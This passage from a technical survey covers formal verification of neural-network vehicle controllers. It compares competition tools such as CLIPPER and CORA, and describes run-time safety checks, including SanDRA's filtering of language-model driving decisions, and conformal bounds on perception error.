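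immrax's times are not directly comparable with the others. It assumes that the network updates its output continuously, whereas the problems specify that each output stays fixed until the next control step. The difference can change the answer. For the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement, but under continuous updates a simulated trajectory violates it. For attitude control, the table of immrax's results marks the requirement as falsified, while the accompanying text reports a proof.

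The competition's aircraft problem resembles the two-level planner because the previous advisory selects which of nine networks to use next. CORA and JuliaReach needed specially written programs for it. CROWN-Reach checked at every step that only one advisory was possible, so it did not have to follow several branches. All three tools also fixed the pilot's acceleration by a rule instead of covering every permitted response. A tool verifying a two-level driving planner would need to handle several branches, because the planner's starting set may lead to several behaviours.

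### Cruise control in detail

The cruise-control problem is the closest to ordinary driving. Its six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. A car's acceleration a does not change at once when the network issues a command c, but follows it with a delay:

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term is air resistance, which depends on the speed v. After half a second, a car that starts with zero acceleration has reached about 63% of the commanded value. The starting ranges are:

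| | Car ahead | Controlled car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The car ahead receives a constant command of −2 m/s². The controlled car's network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues 50 commands over the 5 s horizon. The required distance is again 10 m plus 1.4 s times the controlled car's speed.

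All four tools proved this within about three seconds, and none is reported to have split the starting set. That is impressive because the set spans 20 m in the position of the car ahead, compared with 10 or 30 cm for the turning car in the left-turn experiments. JuliaReach's proof used enclosures that are only linear in the starting state.

However, the problem is easier than it sounds. In the worst case, the cars start 79 m apart and the controlled car is moving at 30.2 m/s. If it simply holds that speed, the car ahead covers about 139.5 m in 5 s and the controlled car covers 151 m. The gap is then still 67.5 m, about 15 m more than required. The controlled car would break the rule only after between 6 and 7 seconds, when the analysis has already ended. (These estimates ignore air resistance and are not from the competition report.)

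It would therefore be enough for the verifier to show that the network never commands more than about 0.9 m/s² of acceleration, without showing that it brakes. Even a fairly loose range enclosure might do this. Extending the horizon to 10 s would be a better test, because the car would then have to slow down and the proof would depend on how hard it brakes.

### CLIPPER turns the whole manoeuvre into one graph

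The tools described so far bound the network and the vehicle with different methods and combine the results at each step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses linear bounds for both. Its tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the closed loop into a single graph with a copy of the network and a copy of the vehicle model for each time step. A verifier can treat this graph as one very deep network whose input is the starting state and whose output is the final state.

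Ordinary network verifiers know linear bounds for a ReLU or a tanh, but not for a vehicle term such as speed · cos(heading), which depends on two variables at once. CLIPPER constructs these bounds from a grid. At each grid point p, it has a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p), chosen so that joining neighbouring points gives a surface below the function and another above it. It then picks any slope a and computes

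lower bound: a · x + (smallest value of L(p) − a · p over all grid points).

The upper bound uses U and the largest value instead. Both bounds are valid for any slope, so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds.

The square x² on [−1, 1] shows how this works. With grid points at −1, 0 and 1, valid lower values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, and valid upper values are 1, 0 and 1. A slope of zero gives −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1. If CLIPPER cuts the interval at 0 and uses a slope of 1 on the right half, it gets

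x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x.

The gap between the bounds has shrunk from 1.25 to 0.25.

### Branch and bound over time

CLIPPER proves a property with the same loop as ReluVal. It computes a bound, looks for a counterexample if the bound doesn't prove the property, then splits the problem and repeats. But CLIPPER carries its linear bounds backward through the graph of the whole manoeuvre, so it can split in more places. It can divide the starting set, fix the sign of a ReLU's input at one time step, or divide the states at an intermediate time.

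An example of the last kind is a car whose speed after three seconds may be anywhere between 6 and 10 m/s. CLIPPER can split the trajectories into two cases, with speeds at that time of at most 8 m/s in one and at least 8 m/s in the other. Every trajectory belongs to at least one case, so the proof still covers all starts. The smaller range of speeds in each case tightens the bounds on the network and the vehicle model. CLIPPER then recomputes the later sets for each case, because those computed for the whole range would be needlessly large.

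Earlier methods also cut sets during a manoeuvre. Harapanahalli and colleagues cut a box when it grew too quickly, and Liu and colleagues cut everything again after a fixed number of steps. CLIPPER instead chooses when to cut, and along which variable, according to the effect on the property being verified. It estimates this effect from the gradient of the bound, much as ReluVal chose which input to bisect.

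By default, CLIPPER first computes a box for each time step, which is faster than analysing the entire manoeuvre at once but loses the relations between variables and between steps. It uses the linear functions across several steps only where the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement.

To test how much the intermediate cuts help, Akinwande and colleagues compared cutting only the starting set with cutting at any time, allowing 96 cells in each test.

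| Problem | Cuts at the start only | Cuts at any time | Reduction in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering to a target | 86 s | 108 s | 1.4 times |
| Attitude control | 2,272 s | 2,619 s | 1.7 times |

These gains are smaller than they appear because volume is the product of the widths of all the variables. A volume 1.4 times smaller with four variables, or 1.7 times smaller with six, means that each side of the box is on average only about 8% shorter. The intermediate cuts also took 15 to 25% more time.

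CLIPPER never split a neuron in the competition problems. In the first pass on the problem of the car steering to a target, only seven of the network's 500 neurons had inputs that could change sign. Most of the error came from the vehicle model, whereas in the hand calculation for the left turn it came from the network.

### Ten solved instances, six proofs

CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances taken from the 2025 competition, compared with eight for CORA. In four instances the requirement does not hold, so no sound tool can prove it, and Akinwande and colleagues count these as solved if the tool computes a reachable set. The table separates these cases from proofs.

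| Tool | Requirements proved | Sets computed for false requirements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

CLIPPER's lead over CORA is therefore a single proof, for attitude control. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the problem for a general optimisation program, could run on only four instances because they need ReLU networks of moderate size. CLIPPER was 3.5 to at least 1,000 times faster on these four. For example, it took 79 seconds for the car steering to a target, while OVERTVerify took four and a half hours.

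CLIPPER's results against CORA were more mixed. CLIPPER proved the cruise-control requirement in 0.5 seconds, compared with 60 for CORA, but CORA was six times faster on the car steering to a target and up to 14 times faster on the robot. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIPPER stores its sets as upright boxes, which cause wrapping error when a vehicle turns. CORA can store tilted sets.

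All these results are for a simplified model in which time advances in steps. The next state is the current state plus its rate of change times the length of the step, a rule called forward Euler. In the hand calculation for the left turn, this rule would leave out the term 0.125 · a from the new position. It also leaves what happens between steps unchecked.

Replacing continuous time with time steps can change whether a requirement holds. In the 2026 competition, several tools proved the requirements for the single pendulum and for two TORA networks in continuous time. In the version with time steps, sampled trajectories indicate that all three requirements fail. Results from the two versions therefore cannot be combined, and a proof for the simplified model does not cover a real car unless the verifier also bounds the error from the time steps.

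The change of model also affected the competing tools. CROWN-Reach works in continuous time, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code. The modified version failed on the cruise-control test, although the original had proved the continuous-time version of that test in about three seconds. The team checked all the tools' settings against those from the competition, but had to run CORA's cruise-control test at a lower precision because the usual setting made CORA crash.

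### Working from both ends

Forward analysis can accumulate more error over a longer manoeuvre, whichever representation it uses. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), from the same group, combines forward and backward analysis, so a verifier can follow the starting set forward for half the manoeuvre and work backward from the goal or the unsafe set for the other half.

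The backward half needs a different kind of set for each proof. To prove that the car avoids a collision, the backward set must contain every state that could lead to one, and the forward set must not touch it. A proof that the car reaches its goal requires the forward set to lie entirely inside a backward set that contains only states from which the car certainly gets there. Extra states would make this second proof unsound, so if the verifier can't compute the backward set exactly, it must leave states out.

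Analyzing part of the time horizon forward and the rest backward gives each error less time to grow. But the backward analysis adds its own errors, so the combination helps only if these are small enough.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

An engineer can also change the network instead of the verifier. The competition's robot problem tests this with two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. Both must steer the robot around an obstacle to a goal within 6 seconds. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states. The other was trained by a method that replaces each state with a small set of states and adjusts the network according to its outputs for the whole set. This discourages the network from reacting very differently to similar states.

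The second network was much easier to verify. CORA's time fell from 412 to 2.3 seconds, and it no longer had to split the starting set. CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells instead of 640, CLIPPER's time fell from 865 to 106 seconds, and JuliaReach succeeded only with the second network. The change in training made CORA about 180 times faster, a far larger gain than the yearly improvements in the tools.

This extends what Huang and colleagues found when they retrained a pendulum controller with a smaller Lipschitz constant. With immrax, a training program can compute how the reachable sets change with the network's weights, so training could directly favour weights that keep the closed loop's reachable sets small.

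A network that is easy to enclose is not necessarily safe. The competition's double pendulum also has a network labelled "more robust", and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that it violates its requirement. JuliaReach found the violation in 0.4 seconds by starting from the highest value of every variable. Training of this kind must also still allow the network to make sharp decisions, so in a two-level driving planner it would suit the motion planners better than the behaviour planner.

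### What limits each tool now

The size of the starting set often limits these tools more than the number of variables does. In the quadrotor problem, six of the 12 variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a range of −0.004 to 0.004, a hundred times narrower in each variable. Covering the full set at that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 because it split only four of the variables and could process much larger boxes.

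The number of variables affects POLAR-Express more directly, because the tool computes a polynomial in all the uncertain starting values for each neuron. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 70 terms in four variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. Wang and colleagues conclude that the available tools, including their own, still do not scale well to systems with many dimensions.

Docking has only four variables and nearly linear motion, yet no tool has solved the competition's version. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit. The starting set also makes the problem hard, because its fastest state has a speed of 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an error of less than 0.01 m/s is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved a version with half the range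 of starting velocities in about 7 seconds. In 2023, POLAR-Express had proved an easier version with a different network, exact starting velocities and starting positions that varied by only 2 m instead of 36 m.

The cart-pole problem is hard to verify because it has many control steps. A network balances a pole on a moving cart for 10 s and updates its output every 0.02 s, for a total of 500 steps. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle must stay within 0.001 of their targets. CORA succeeded only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set's volume, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

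CLIPPER's performance depends most on the vehicle model, because turning enlarges its boxes and curved functions loosen its linear bounds. The competition's networks are too small to show how well it handles large ones, so Akinwande and colleagues also tested an emergency-braking system that takes images as input. A second network generates the image for each distance to the obstacle. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some by a simple argument about braking that does not involve the network, and left 2,752 open. The system has only two state variables and linear motion, so the network is the main difficulty.

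## Large planners, run-time checks and uncertain perception, 2020–2026

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) report in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that planners that generate whole trajectories often have millions of parameters, while verification tools can handle controllers with only a few hundred neurons. In one of their tests, the reachable set computed for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew out of bounds, although the actual trajectories did not. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that developers often limit learned planners to higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and use more predictable conventional methods at lower levels as a safeguard.

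A proof is still possible for something smaller than the whole planner, such as a single plan or a small network that carries out the plan. Sensors need a different approach because no exact formula gives the camera image for each state of the car.

### Checking each plan before the car follows it

Online verification runs in the car while it drives. Christian Pek and colleagues presented the approach in 2020 in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*. It checks the plan and ignores how the planner produced it, so the size of the planner doesn't matter. In each planning cycle, the car does the following:

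1. For every other road user, compute all the places it could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds if it obeys the traffic rules and the limits of its brakes and engine.
2. Check that the planner's new trajectory avoids all these places.
3. Look for a fail-safe manoeuvre that leads from this trajectory to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
4. If both steps succeed, follow the new trajectory and store the fail-safe manoeuvre.
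5. If either fails, carry out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) calls the end state of such a manoeuvre "invariably safe". This could be following the vehicle ahead on a highway under a cruise controller that has been separately proved correct, or, in the left turn, a standstill before the conflict area.

The safety argument is an induction over the cycles. If the car has a fail-safe manoeuvre at the start, it either finds a new one in the next cycle or carries out the one it has. It therefore always has a safe way to continue, provided other road users stay within the predicted sets. The guarantee is that the car will not cause an accident, but a driver who runs a red light can still hit it.

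Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre available requires some distance from the vehicle ahead. Lin and colleagues use a formula that follows from the two stopping distances:

safe distance = v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁) + v · t

Here v and b are the car's own speed and strongest braking, v₁ and b₁ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. For example, if both drive at 20 m/s, the car reacts in 0.4 s and brakes at 6 m/s², and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of 33.3 − 25 + 8 = 16.3 m.

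Online verification works with any planner, but it checks only the current plan in the current situation, and it can't be used to predict how often the car will have to abandon its plan and brake. A proof over all starting states shows before the car is sold that the planner never causes a collision in the model. However, a proof done before sale has to cover the possible positions of the surrounding traffic with a large set, while online verification uses the real positions.

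### A robot that switches between two controllers

The tools from the previous sections can also run during driving if they are fast enough. In *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this with POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. A network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, trained on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, steers the robot through a left turn between walls. Yang and colleagues then placed obstacles of random size in the robot's way. The network has no input for obstacles, so it can't avoid them by itself.

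Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computes the set of positions the robot could reach from its current state under the network's control over the next ten verification steps. If this reachable set overlaps an obstacle that the scanner has detected, a second controller takes over and drives the robot counterclockwise around the obstacle at a constant distance. POLAR-Express keeps checking the network, which resumes control once its reachable set no longer overlaps an obstacle.

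Starting from a single state makes the calculation much easier than a proof over a large starting set, but only polynomials of degree 3 or lower kept the average computing time below 0.2 seconds. With a horizon of ten steps, the obstacle-avoidance controller ran for 21.0 seconds, or 27% of the trip. With 30 steps, it ran for 29.0 seconds, or 32%, which implies that the whole trip took about 89 seconds instead of 78. With a longer horizon, the robot detects obstacles earlier, but the computation takes longer and the computed set contains more states that the robot cannot reach, so the robot leaves its route when it may not need to.

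In the reported runs, the robot avoided both single and multiple obstacles. Yang and colleagues' scheme is weaker than Pek and colleagues' because it assumes without proof that the second controller is safe. The check establishes that the robot will not hit anything within the horizon under the network's control, but not that the second controller could still avoid a collision from wherever the robot is when that controller takes over. Yang and colleagues also point out that the second controller may bring the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.

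Computing time matters more in traffic, where a car has to consider several moving vehicles. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) try to reduce it by training a network to predict the reachable set one time step ahead. The network takes the ranges of six state variables and two control inputs and returns the ranges of the state variables at the next step. It is trained on examples from a slower calculation with sets. But a predicted set can be slightly too small, and the check may then return "safe" when a collision is possible. Using such a network in a proof would require a guaranteed bound on its error.

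### Filtering a language model's decisions

Some recent planners are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can choose a manoeuvre from a written description of the traffic. They are far too large for reachable-set methods to enclose their outputs, which sometimes include made-up facts or manoeuvres that the car can't carry out. Lin and colleagues' system, SanDRA, prompts such a model for a ranked list of three decisions and checks them in order. Each decision combines one of four actions along the road (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate, stop) with one of three actions across it (stay in lane, change left, change right).

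SanDRA translates each decision into a precise condition. "Accelerate" means the acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout the horizon. "Change left" means the car reaches the left lane at some point and stays there until the horizon ends. SanDRA can also add traffic rules as conditions, such as the safe distance described above, a speed limit and a ban on braking hard without reason. It then computes all states the car could reach while meeting these conditions and removes those that overlap the predicted positions of other vehicles. A decision passes if some states remain at every time step. If none of the three decisions passes, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

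In one example, a car approaches an intersection at 7.7 m/s and the passenger tells it to drive faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposes accelerating into the right lane, moving into the right lane at constant speed, or decelerating in the current lane. The reachable set for the first proposal becomes empty after 2.4 s because the vehicle ahead blocks the remaining space. The second also leads to an empty set, and the third passes. When the traffic rules are included, the third fails too, because the car is already moving too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard. SanDRA then stops the car.

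In the earlier sections, the reachable set contained every state that one particular planner could lead to, and all of those states had to be safe. SanDRA's set contains every state that the car could reach under any permitted acceleration, and only some of them have to remain after the unsafe ones are removed. Over-approximation therefore has the opposite effect. If the computed set is empty, the true set is empty too, so SanDRA never rejects a decision that the car could carry out safely under the predicted traffic. If some states remain, they may all be extra states that no real trajectory reaches.

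Lin and colleagues describe decisions that pass SanDRA's test as provably safe, but passing the test alone means only that the decisions were not ruled out. SanDRA treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within fixed limits, which a real car can't do, so the reachable set probably includes states a real car can't reach. Proving safety requires a specific trajectory within the set that obeys the vehicle model, or a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. SanDRA's design includes both.

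The tests compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that draws on a memory of past situations. Each method had 30 runs in a highway simulator in each of three traffic settings. The label "most likely" marks SanDRA runs that used constant speeds for other vehicles, and "all movements" marks runs that used sets of their possible positions.

| Method | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic | Time spent in fail-safe braking |
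|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% | – |
| SanDRA, most likely | 83% | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely, with traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all movements, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

The middle columns show the percentage of runs without a collision. Predicting all movements eliminated collisions without much extra braking. In lighter traffic, the car covered 113.6 m on average, almost as far as DiLu's 116.5 m. Adding the traffic rules reduced the average to 85.6 m. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it first had to brake to create a legal gap.

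The single collision in the third row shows why a fallback must be ready before the car needs it. According to Lin and colleagues, fail-safe braking can fail when the car has relied on the most likely prediction, because the car may already have no safe action left. The simulator has no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used its "slower" command with stronger braking as a substitute for a verified manoeuvre. The results support the choice of prediction, but they do not test the complete scheme with its stored manoeuvres. A system that crashed in 5% of runs would still have about a one in five chance of completing 30 independent runs without a crash.

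Predicting all movements is practical only over a short horizon. SanDRA predicts all movements for 1.6 s and the most likely movements for 3 s. It allows for other vehicles accelerating at up to 12 m/s², so after 1.6 s a vehicle may be 15 m farther along than at constant speed. After 3 s, the difference would be 54 m, and the predicted sets would block most of a busy road.

The reachability check takes 0.033 s on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 s to produce each list of decisions, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 139 m. A much smaller model running on a local computer took 0.67 s. In the highway test, the car made five decisions per simulated second with GPT-4o, so the simulation must have paused for each response. Checking all twelve combinations of actions was faster than querying either model. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the language model, which chooses among the decisions that pass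 the check.

### A small network around a large one

An engineer can obtain a proof before the vehicle drives by fixing the plan and verifying only the controller that follows it. Nath and colleagues do this for generative motion planners, networks that learn from example trajectories and produce new ones. Some turn random numbers into a trajectory step by step, and others read an image and a written instruction. Such a planner may pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Its trajectories can also be unsafe or impossible for the vehicle to follow exactly.

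Nath and colleagues train a tracking controller with at most 100 neurons. In most of their tests, it has two hidden layers of 8 neurons each. It takes the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few points of the plan, and outputs a control input that reduces them. The same controller works for different plans, including plans from generators not used in training.

The method builds a library of verified plans in advance:

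1. Ask the generator for a plan and discard it if the plan itself hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Treat the plan as a fixed list of numbers, so that only the controller and the vehicle model remain to be enclosed.
3. Unroll the whole manoeuvre, usually 100 time steps, into one graph, and use linear bounds to enclose the vehicle's states for every start in a given box and every disturbance up to a given size.
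4. If all the computed sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, add the plan and its sets to the library. Otherwise, try another plan.

When the vehicle is about to move, the generator produces a new plan as usual. The vehicle then selects the most similar plan from the library, measured by the sum of squared distances between corresponding points, and follows that plan instead, using the tracking controller. The certified region is the box of starting states from step 3.

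This keeps the generator's behaviour only if the library contains something close to each new plan. Suppose that p is the probability that the generator produces a plan within a chosen distance of the new one. After C independent samples, the probability that none of them is that close is (1 − p)ᶜ, which is at most e^(−pC). To reduce it to α, the engineer needs at most

C = ln(1/α)/p

samples. For α = 0.05, that is about 30 samples if p is 0.1, and 300 if p is 0.01. The theorem assumes a vehicle without random disturbances and that all the nearby plans would themselves pass verification. Rare manoeuvres, which may be the ones that matter in an emergency, take the most samples to cover.

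Nath and colleagues tested the method on a model of a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Of 126 plans sampled from one generator, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter carried them out without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the tracking controller followed them. For 108 plans from a second generator, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. For a wheeled robot with plans from an image-and-text model, only 16% of 50 trials were safe even with the tracking controller. In each case, the team could certify plans that are safe from every state in the starting box.

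The increase to 100% comes as much from selecting plans as from the controller, because the library excludes every plan that fails. Simulations could also rule out many bad plans, but they can miss rare failures. In another test, only seven of a million simulated flights along one plan ended in a collision, while the computed sets overlapped the obstacle and revealed the danger immediately.

Verification took about two minutes per plan for this quadcopter and 36 minutes for one with 12 state variables, far too long to run during a manoeuvre. If obstacles move, however, the vehicle can compare their new positions with the stored sets, a check that took 0.12 s. To cover a larger starting set, Nath and colleagues divide it into cells and give each cell its own plan, so the controller never has to bring the vehicle back from far away.

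This method proves nothing about the generator, which may propose a plan that leads to a collision every time. The vehicle stays safe only because it follows a different plan. The proofs also concern ground robots and quadcopters among known obstacles, in a model that advances in time steps of 0.05 or 0.1 s. On a road, the vehicle would have to check its stored plans against all possible movements of the surrounding traffic. If no stored plan passed, it would need a fail-safe manoeuvre, as in online verification.

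### Bounding perception error region by region

These methods assume that the vehicle knows its own position and the positions of the obstacles, much as the left-turn planner of 2022 received its exact state at every step. When the vehicle relies on a camera, a second network has to estimate the position from an image. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write the estimate as the true value plus an error and use recorded data to bound the error, which avoids modelling the image.

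The bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions. Suppose an engineer records 99 drives and notes the largest perception error in each. If a new drive comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest recorded error.

A single bound for the whole drive would often be much too large, because perception is worse in some places than in others. Earlier methods used a different bound for each time step. Waite and colleagues instead divide the state space into regions, as follows:

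1. Record many drives with both the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Choose M regions that together cover the state space.
3. For each region, find the largest error that occurred there in each drive, and sort these values.
4. Take as the region's bound a value that a new drive will exceed with probability at most α/M.
5. Compute reachable sets for the closed loop, and allow any error up to the bound of the region that the vehicle is in.

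The probability that at least one of the M bounds fails is at most M · α/M = α. Waite and colleagues use α = 0.05, so all the bounds hold throughout a new drive with probability at least 95%. When they all hold, the vehicle stays inside the computed sets.

More regions can separate good perception from bad, but each bound must then allow for rarer errors. With 1,500 recorded drives, the bound is the 75th largest error for a single region, but the tenth largest in each region when there are seven. Waite and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best candidates. The algorithm prioritises small bounds in places that the vehicle visits often and early in the drive, since early errors have more time to grow.

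They tested the method on Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from a picture. They trained this network on images with different levels of contrast and then blurred the images during the recorded drives. With seven regions, the largest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.115 wide, about half the 0.225 with bounds that depend on time. In a later comparison, better-tuned time-based bounds reduced this advantage, giving a width of 0.177 compared with 0.115.

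Choosing the regions well matters more than using many. Three regions chosen by the genetic algorithm gave the same width, 0.203, as seven equal regions.

### Merging the branches

The regions slow verification. If a reachable set crosses a border between two regions, the verifier must follow one branch with the first region's error bound and another with the second's. Each branch may cross another border in the next step. Waite and colleagues remove any branch that lies entirely inside another, but the analysis with seven regions still took an average of 5,249 s for each small interval of starting positions, compared with 1,044 s for the time-based bounds.

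In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) also merge branches that are similar but not identical. The user sets a maximum number of branches. When a step produces more, the program groups those whose sets have nearby centres and encloses each group in one Taylor model. The new polynomial is the average of the old ones, and the error interval is wide enough to cover the differences. For example, if x₀ is the starting state and two branches are 0.5x₀ and 0.5x₀ + 0.1, the merged branch is 0.5x₀ + 0.05 with an error of ±0.05.

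The test system is again the small racing car in a hallway with a right-angle turn. A network and a filter use 21 laser readings to estimate the car's heading and its distance from a reference path. The controller turns the wheels fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the sum of these two errors. Whenever the computed range of this sum includes zero, the verifier must follow both steering commands, which causes far more branches than the borders between regions do. The following results are for nine regions and 50 control steps, or 5 s of driving.

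| Maximum branches per step | Total area of reachable sets (m²) | Smallest proved distance from a wall (cm) | Computing time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 | 9.0 | 49 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 19.9 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 20.95 | 109 |
| 200 | 2.48 | 20.95 | 165 |
| 300 | 2.46 | 20.95 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.45 | 20.95 | 336 |

Verification with a limit of 100 branches proves the same minimum distance from the wall as with a limit of 500, in a third of the time. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, when there are still few branches. Merging adds most of its extra states later, where the hallway leaves more room. An engineer who only needs to rule out a collision can therefore set a much lower branch limit than one who needs accurate reachable sets for the whole trajectory.

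State-based bounds improved only slightly on time-based bounds for this car. With 300 branches, the state-based bounds gave an area of 2.46 m² and a distance of 20.95 cm, while the best time-based results were 2.47 m² and 19.99 cm. Of 2,000 further drives, 97.5% stayed within the state-based error bounds, more than the required 95%, so these bounds are probably still larger than necessary.

### A guarantee for most drives

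Past errors cannot rule out a larger error in the future, so the guarantee becomes statistical. It covers at least 95% of drives, whereas the earlier proofs covered every state and trajectory of the model. The remaining drives may still avoid a collision, but the proof does not guarantee it.

A car would need a much higher probability. For the bound in a region to be finite, the engineer needs at least M/α − 1 recorded drives. With seven regions and α = 0.05, 139 drives are enough. To reduce α to one in a million, the engineer would need about seven million drives, each with the true state recorded at every step. (This follows from the formula for the bound and is not a figure from either paper.)

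The new drive must also take place under the same conditions as the recorded drives, although the perception network doesn't have to be trained for those conditions, as the test with blurred images shows. In the earlier racing-car experiment, reflective surfaces in the real hallway made cars with verified networks crash. The errors caused by reflections would have appeared in recordings from that hallway but not in recordings from a simulator without reflections. A new controller also requires new recordings, because it takes the car to different places.

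### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another way to include a camera is to train a network that generates an image for any given state. The verifier connects this generator to the network that reads the images, forming one large network that maps the state to the control input. Existing tools can enclose this network's outputs. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) use this surrogate approach for camera-based control, and the emergency-braking system on which Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER has the same structure.

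A proof with a surrogate covers every state in the starting set and every image that the generator can produce for those states, so its guarantee is not probabilistic. But the proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce. Geng and colleagues doubt that learned generators are valid substitutes for the real environment, and add that analysing individual pixels in a closed loop is hard to scale. The cells that CLIPPER left undecided in the braking problem illustrate the difficulty of scaling.

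The conformal method scales better with image size because the verifier does not process images. It also covers any disturbance that occurs in the recordings, even if nobody thought to model it. If fog hides an obstacle, a proof that uses a surrogate does not apply unless the generator can produce foggy images. Conformal bounds require the recorded drives to include fog about as often as the car will encounter it.
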